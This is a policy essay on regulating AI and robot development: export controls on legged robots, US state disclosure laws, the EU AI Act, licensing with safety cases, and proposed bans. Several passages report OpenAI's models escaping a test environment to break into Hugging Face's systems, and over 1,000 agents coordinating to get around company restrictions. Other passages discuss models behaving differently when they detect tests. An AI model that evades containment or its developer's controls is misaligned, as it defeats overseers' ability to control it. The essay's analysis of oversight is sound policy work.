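| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The controls also cover joint units designed for these robots if the joint's torque (turning force) exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of joint. The commerce ministry says the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Reuters suggests in The Standard's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* that Beijing may also want to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage.

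Robots with one or two legs are exempt unless someone can join them together into a controlled robot. The exemption protects the export trade in humanoids, which may be why it exists even though Reuters had reported in September that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military humanoids.

The rules on software and technology have no such exemption. They apply to items designed specifically for any type of legged robot, which the announcement defines as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs. This includes humanoids. The controlled software includes simulators and systems for collecting data and training models. The ten controlled technologies include dexterous hands, movement control and task decision-making. Because they cover tools and knowledge used in development, these rules are among the few on robots that directly restrict what a developer may share before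 it has a product.

The restriction can also apply inside China. Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025), a commentary on earlier controls, explains that "technology" in China's control list includes the specialised knowledge needed for research and development. Giving it to a foreign person or organisation within China counts as an export. A Chinese laboratory might therefore need a licence to explain its walking controller to a visiting foreign engineer.

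The rules don't make clear how much research is exempt. The robot announcement exempts technology for basic research in only one of its ten categories, movement and operation control. But according to the same commentary, the control list already has a general exclusion for technology in basic scientific research and in the public domain. If so, the specific exemption is redundant, unless the ministry meant that basic research in the other nine categories is not exempt. In that case, basic research on dexterous hands may need a licence. A cautious laboratory would probably ask the ministry before collaborating abroad.

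If the invented company were Chinese, it could ship its humanoid to a customer in Berlin without a licence for the body, even if the robot weighed 90 kilograms. It would need a licence to send a German partner the system it built to train the control model. It is less clear whether it would need one for the robot operating system, which is on the list of controlled software but travels inside an exempt machine. According to IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, exporters whose goods come close to a threshold must state the actual figures on the customs form, and customs can hold the shipment if it doubts them.

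### Why most rules concern the machine

The simplest explanation is that governments extended institutions they already had. The FCC already authorised radio equipment, customs officers already checked exports, and Europe has regulated dangerous machinery for decades. None of these institutions was set up to supervise a research programme, so a law on robot research would need new officials who understood the research.

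A machine is also much easier to measure than software. An inspector can check whether a robot weighs 80 kilograms, runs at 20 kilometres an hour or climbs 30 centimetres. China's announcement gives numbers like these for robots and joints. It gives none for software and relies instead on what the software was "specifically designed" to do. The drafters probably had no better option, since there is no agreed unit for how well a program makes decisions.

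A government that worries about spying, armed robot dogs or lonely people falling in love with machines can address much of the problem by regulating how robots are sold or used. It has little reason to restrict the research, which it often funds.

The weakness of this approach is that the maker can replace a robot's software after the inspection. A humanoid that could only fold towels might be able to use a kitchen knife after an update, without any change to its body. The Chinese guidelines call for a new risk assessment after a major update, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to consider in advance how the machine will evolve. Both depend heavily on the developer noticing important changes.

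A compute threshold would not solve the problem, because the models that control robots are small. Published figures are scarce and a little old. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues reported in *OpenVLA* (2024) that they trained a control model with 7 billion parameters, as many as the invented company's, in about 21,500 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format that developers usually use for training, which gives an upper limit:

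21,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

The real figure is probably well below this, since chips rarely run at full speed. Even the upper limit is only about a seventeenth of the invented company's 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. One reason is that the OpenVLA team started from Llama 2, a language model Meta had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that earlier run took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, several times as much as the robot training.

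Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a control model for humanoids with about 2 billion parameters. Training it took roughly 50,000 chip-hours on the faster H100s. At the rate in the European Commission's worked example, that is about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, or a fifth of the invented company's run. The invented run is therefore large compared with these two projects, mainly because the company trains its model from scratch. Newer models may well be larger.

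All three runs are far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A legislature could lower the threshold to 10²² to include them, but it would then also cover Llama 2 and many other language models that have never controlled a robot. The legislature would still learn little about which robots are dangerous, because the danger also depends on a robot's body.

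## The case for disclosure and audit during development

Measuring a robot's weight and walking speed reveals almost nothing about how its maker trained it. Supporters of disclosure laws want the state to have such information before it decides what, if anything, to forbid. These laws would require developers to publish how they handle dangerous capabilities and to report accidents and internal risks to an official. The strictest version would also require them to let an outside auditor check what they disclose. Developers would still choose their own research without needing anyone's approval.

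The major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but the New York State Legislature found in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. It therefore wanted mandatory, standardised disclosure and prompt reports of incidents, so that the government would notice if dangerous capabilities emerged.

Disclosure and audit suit a legislature that does not yet know which projects are dangerous. Licensing requires officials to judge a training run by what it might produce, whereas a reporting duty mostly requires the developer to write down what it already knows. If the reports are alarming, the legislature can pass a stronger law and will have better evidence for it. The argument depends on the warning coming early enough to prevent the harm, and on somebody acting on it.

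### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required annual outside audits from 2026.

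Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) instead attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry.

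The first reason seems inconsistent with his signing SB 53 exactly a year later, since that law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. But a law with more modest aims may also be less likely to create a false sense of security.

Between the two bills, a group of experts convened by Newsom published a report that strongly emphasised transparency, and Wiener amended SB 53 to reflect it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic, which backed SB 53, described the group's approach as "trust but verify", La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. SB 53 only partly fits that description, because it left out the audits that would have provided much of the verification. Wiener has predicted that audits could return under California's next governor.

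### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws. All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

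| Duty | Can it apply before release? | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties |
| File a disclosure statement | Yes, before development | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
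| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Publish a transparency report | No, due at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo an independent audit | Yes | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The earliest duty is to file a disclosure statement. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop a frontier model, even partly within the state, until it has filed one and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement works more like a company register than a licence, because the statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people but need not describe the model. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of the fees it owes.

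The safety framework contains more useful information. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so it may need a framework long before it has anything to release.

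The company sets the thresholds in its own framework, and the state requires it to follow that framework. The attorney general can therefore enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. However, the company may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The summaries of risks from internal use go to a state agency, which in California is the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are the main source of official information about models that nobody outside the company can use. All three states exempt them from public-records laws, so journalists and rival laboratories can't read them. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments.

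### Who checks the reports?

Only Illinois requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's law the first in America to do so for large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that this happens on its premises and without note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

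The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. That is probably a little generous, because the auditor mainly judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company could pass by following a weak framework, even if its model was dangerous.

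California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029, and create a voluntary state credential for verification organisations. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit can reduce a developer's liability for harm. Days later, Newsom issued an order that raises the possibility of placing these organisations on site at frontier companies, where they could see problems that are never written down.

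### The European duties

The EU's AI Act applies to smaller training runs and requires more. Its threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a tenth of the American one. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, some will have to notify the Commission before the run has finished.

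Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to mitigate goes beyond disclosure, because a provider that fully describes a risk but does nothing about it still breaks the law.

As adopted in 2024, the Act allows these providers to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

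### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the attack met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and no injuries were reported. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Published accounts describe no harm on that scale.

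The remaining possibility is that a model used deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The New York and Illinois laws, which state this explicitly, also require the behaviour to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and they exclude behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so that exclusion might not apply. But escaping a test environment through a security flaw isn't obviously deception, and a developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude there was nothing to report.

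The regular summaries might have been more useful, because OpenAI used the main model only internally. But they summarise OpenAI's own assessments, and OpenAI missed several of the warning signs. An auditor might have noticed those signs in the test logs, but would not have found them by reading only the framework.

Congress may close part of this gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier developers, to expand incident reporting. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a developer's AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

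### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
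- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

On paper, some of this goes further than the state laws. California and New York do not require an audit, and none of the three states requires a board committee. The auditor also has a better question to answer than auditors in Illinois do, because it is about whether the controls work as intended and not mainly about whether the company has complied with a statute. The promise about hacking addresses what went wrong in July.

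But the four commitments include no deadlines or penalties, and they do not require companies to send the results to the government or publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The commitments apply only to companies that signed, whereas a statute covers every developer above its threshold. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). The text states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

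The voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026 can last up to a month, Newsday reports. The framework for them is confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to make it public.

The White House has been much less supportive of state laws that mandate disclosure. In February 2026 it told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. The bill then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

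### Does disclosure stop anything?

People who fear catastrophe object that a developer could file every document on time, describe an alarming risk and keep training. None of the three state laws gives the regulator power to halt a training run because the model looks dangerous. The fines are also small for these companies. A first penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million.

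Supporters can reply that disclosure restrains companies in other ways. Employees can hold their managers to a published framework, and the Illinois law forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation. Legislators can also use the information disclosed. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that combines mandatory incident reporting with government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Under such a system, the government would use disclosures to decide when to halt a deployment.

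The reply is fairly convincing if the danger grows slowly, for example if a company relaxes its standards a little with each model. It is much less convincing if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, or if the company doesn't understand what it has built. There is also little evidence yet on whether these laws change what developers do. Wiener himself said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53. The New York State Legislature will not receive its first official report on incidents until 2028, and Illinois legislators may have to wait until January 2029.

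### What disclosure costs small developers

The opposite objection is that paperwork favours large companies, which can afford compliance departments. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and might drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

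That is a reasonable worry about state AI laws in general, but a weak objection to these three. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, an audit or regular summaries. If it trains a model above the threshold, it must publish the short transparency report and report critical incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

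The exemption for small companies may be too generous because it depends on revenue, which is a poor measure of how capable a model is. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and almost no customers could train one of the world's most powerful models and still avoid most of the duties. New York's original version instead combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and that test would have covered such a company.

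Schruers has a stronger point about duplication. A company operating in all three states must report the same incident by different deadlines and renew its disclosure statement on two schedules. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers far more than disclosure by frontier developers.

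A federal law could remove the duplication while keeping the duties. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would preserve more protective state laws, so large developers might still have to meet Illinois's audit requirement separately. The New York and Illinois laws already partly address this by letting developers meet some state duties through equivalent federal rules if the state regulator has recognised them.

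### Whether the household humanoid's maker would be covered

Almost certainly, none of these duties would apply to the invented company. Its training run of 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP is about 240 times too small for the American laws and 24 times too small for the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, which have lighter duties such as technical documentation. The company's run exceeds that threshold, but the guidelines' criteria also include generating language, images or video, and the company's model generates movements.

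Suppose the company instead adapted another firm's frontier model to control its robots. The three state laws count the computing power used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning, so the adapted model might also qualify as a frontier model. But New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company would have used only a tiny fraction of that amount, so the duties would probably stay with the supplier.

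The supplier's published reports would be of limited help to the company. They would describe what the model is for and summarise the supplier's assessments of catastrophic risk, which covers only harms far larger than a household accident. The supplier would not have to report whether a robot running the model might pour boiling water over a child.

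## The case for requiring approval before development

An approval law would make a developer wait until an official, or someone the state had authorised, agreed that the work could go ahead, whereas a disclosure law lets the developer report a risk and carry on. Supporters compare approval with how governments treat other technologies that can kill many people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the risks were now clear enough to justify requiring more than transparency. He wants AI regulators to be modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

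Approval comes at different stages in different industries. An American power company needs permission before it builds a reactor. A drug company can study a new compound in its laboratory without the drug regulator's consent, but needs clearance before testing it on people and again before selling it. Approval for an AI model can wait until release if a training run is like laboratory chemistry, but has to come earlier if the run itself can hurt people, as a drug trial can. The attack on Hugging Face supports the comparison with a drug trial, at least for models that can break into computers.

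### Where the proposal came from

Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) sets out the argument for licences and warns that requiring one only to deploy a frontier model widely, and not to develop it, may be inadequate. A developer's internal use of a model carries risks, and someone could steal or leak the model before its release. Some developers may never release a model and instead sell what it helps them invent.

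Development licences are unusual, but some exist. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate and must follow flight restrictions. Most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the riskiest work, and thought that requiring them for the systems of 2023 might be excessive. Others supported licensing more strongly. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, both backed licensing before the US Senate. Altman spoke of risk assessments before deployment, while Matheny also wanted guardrails on the models companies were building and the compute they used.

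### How a licence would work

A legislature would first decide who must apply. It could license each training run, or license the company and let it start runs under agreed rules. Anthropic's June 2026 framework offers one possible test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover rich start-ups without customers, which escape most duties under the state disclosure laws.

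The applicant would file a plan describing the model, the data, the compute and the precautions. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests requiring protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. A stricter law would require a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the training run is safe enough.

A government agency could review the application itself or rely on private assessors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's latest outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would let government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests. The reviewer might approve a training run on condition that the developer reports back partway through, or that the model has no live internet access, which OpenAI now considers the responsible way to train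 frontier models.

Finally, the authority could withdraw the licence if the developer broke a condition or if new evidence undermined the plan. Losing the licence would matter much more to a large developer than a $1 million fine, because the developer would have to stop training.

### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning. Unlike a test report, which only gives results, a safety case must also explain why the results justify its conclusion, so that a reviewer can look for weak steps in the argument.

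Suppose a developer claims that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It might argue that training is not teaching the model to break rules, that the model would fail if it tried to escape, and that staff would notice and stop it if it succeeded. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the model broke out of the test environment, for example, that would undermine the second claim but not the first.

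On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The proposal is narrower than a licence for all training because it does not mention pre-training.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the evidence OpenAI wants:

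- On alignment, people and automated tools check the training data and repair exercises that a model could pass by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- On containment, the team secures both the test environment and the infrastructure around it, keeps trying to break through, and stores tamper-proof records of what the model did.
- On monitoring, the system pauses the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

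Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case then looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run.

The dissent report is a good idea that a licensing law could copy. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, which loses money when a training run stops. Making the safety case a legal condition would give the final decision to a reviewer without that financial interest. The reviewer would still depend on evidence the developer gathered, so the law would need to guarantee access to the original records.

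OpenAI also concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. An honest developer might never meet aviation's standard of proof, but approval under a much weaker standard might reassure the public more than it should.

### What the bills would require

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, wrote one of the fuller early proposals. Its *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft offered to Congress, combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The organisation described the draft's 2025 successor as a bill on testing requirements.

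U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made a similar retreat. Their 2023 framework proposed licensing developers on condition that they maintained programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, does not require a licence. It would create a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the parameters). They could not release a system outside the company until they had complied.

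The bill therefore restricts deployment but not training. It doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer could take part, receive a very poor report and still legally release the model.

The fine is at least $1 million a day, and it applies both to developers that refuse to take part and to those that release a model without complying. Kwon and Casper found no means of enforcement before a system left the company, but the fine for refusing to take part seems to provide one. It is less clear when the duty to take part would begin. The bill counts a company as a developer if it takes steps to start a training run, but defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold.

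The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no progress since the bill went to committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

The FRONTIER Act allows development by default but lets the government intervene. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, not the developer. Harmless projects would not have to wait for approval, but officials would need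 to recognise a danger in time to act, and requiring the risk to be "imminent" may stop them from acting early enough.

Amodei's November outline comes closer to requiring a licence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests backed by a government power to block models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. Most companies could presumably proceed without a permit, but the government could stop training if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further and require federal permission to develop advanced models.

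Congress has passed none of these bills, but the government has already blocked a model. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a "de facto licensing regime". The order restricted access rather than training, but it weakens the argument that officials would stay out of such decisions if Congress rejected a licensing law. A statute could at least give developers published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

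### Can a regulator judge a model that does not yet exist?

Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers might learn to predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and compute, but a licensing authority could not rely on such predictions today.

Even if a regulator can't predict what a training run will produce, it could judge the precautions. The test environment, the alarms and the protection of the weights all exist before the run starts, and an inspector can try to defeat them. In this respect, a licence for a training run would resemble a licence for a laboratory that handles dangerous germs, where an inspector can check the seals on the doors without knowing the result of every experiment.

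The authority could also approve a run in stages. Developers commonly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, partway through training, and *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests requiring risk assessments at that point. An authority might approve the first tenth of a run, examine the checkpoint, and decide on the rest. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before external release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

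Staged approval requires a way to measure when a model has reached the next stage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

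Staged approval answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A model could gain a dangerous ability between two checkpoints, or behave safely because it detects that it is being tested. The authority would then depend on containment, which is a reason to inspect the containment first.

### Would licences protect the incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's rules would let established companies write the law and shut others out, because those companies can afford "armies of lawyers". He also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

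President Trump raised the opposite doubt in September, when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One answer, based on Le Pogam's argument, is that a costly rule can still help a company if it costs rivals more. This is a good reason to distrust the details of any company's proposal, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

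High thresholds would protect most small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. A small firm would then not need a licence merely because of the kind of model it built. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggests subsidies for smaller organisations.

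The problem remains for a company just growing large enough to compete. It would then need its first licence, while its rivals would already have compliance staff and old safety cases to adapt. A company spending $1 billion a year on research can probably afford the paperwork. A slow decision would hurt it more than the paperwork, because it might be paying for idle chips and have no income from older products.

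### What delay would cost

Precautions can make AI development slower and more expensive. OpenAI reported that its tighter security in 2026 caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run models) of the activity it monitored. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

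Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors, even though he called that delay "very substantial". In his view, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

Long reviews could use up such a lead quickly. Reviews of 90 days each before training, internal use and release would add about nine months. That is a strong argument against three full reviews in a row, but a weaker one against approval in general, because the agency could review a plan while the developer prepared the data, or test a checkpoint while training continued. The law could also treat silence as consent after a deadline. American drug companies, for example, may generally start human trials 30 days after filing an application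 unless the regulator objects.

Companies already delay some projects voluntarily, so a licensing requirement would not cause all of the delay. It might also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and a common rule would make its domestic rivals wait too. Delaying safety research would be harder to justify because it could make later models more dangerous, so a licensing law would probably need a faster approval route for that research.

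### Who would do the reviewing?

The hardest practical objection seems to be the shortage of expertise. Few people understand how frontier AI models are trained, and an agency would have to compete with developers to hire them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who know much less than the companies they supervise may end up serving those companies' interests. Their remedies include independent advice, rotating staff between roles, and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated.

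Hiring would not solve the whole problem, because experts lack settled methods. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with mature industries such as nuclear power, and warns that research alone could take decades to bring AI risk management to the same level. He recommends trying rough safety practices early and revising them often. A licensing law could allow this by letting an agency set and update the rules for what a safety case must contain, though companies would then find it harder to plan.

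Outside assessors would help make up for a shortage of government staff. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers, and Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. Since only a few companies train the largest models, a small agency with good outside help might be enough. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill sensibly has officials gain experience of testing before they recommend licences, but a year of preparation is long in a field where companies worry about delays of six weeks.

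### What the household humanoid's maker would need

The hypothetical company would probably not need a licence, because its training run is far below the compute threshold that Anthropic's framework and the EU both use. If it did need one, a 90-day review would take nine times as long as its ten-day run.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, without defining "substantially". A company that retrained a frontier model to move a robot's arms might well qualify. If it did, it would have to join the federal testing programme before selling the robots, and could face a daily fine if it didn't join. It might also have to hand over the model's original training data, which it would never have seen.

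A legislature that wanted to license risky robot development itself could copy the rules for experimental aircraft. The company would first train the control model in simulation. It would then need permission to run a prototype in a closed hall with limits on speed and grip strength, and further permission before technicians could work within the robot's reach. At each stage, an inspector could measure the robot's grip strength and test the stop button.

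## The case for a ban or a pause

A licensing system makes sense only if some applicants can show that their project is safe enough. People who want to ban artificial superintelligence think no developer could show this, so they want the law to forbid the work. People who want a pause think developers may be able to show it one day, but should stop until the government has written rules. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills based on these views.

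### Why the law would have to come first

Sanders bases his argument on what the companies admit. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, "it is irresponsible in my view to allow them to move ..." (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). His main evidence is the Hugging Face attack. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office emphasises that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through tens of thousands of messages to get around the company's restrictions.

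Some people inside the companies agree with him. The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain. He thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

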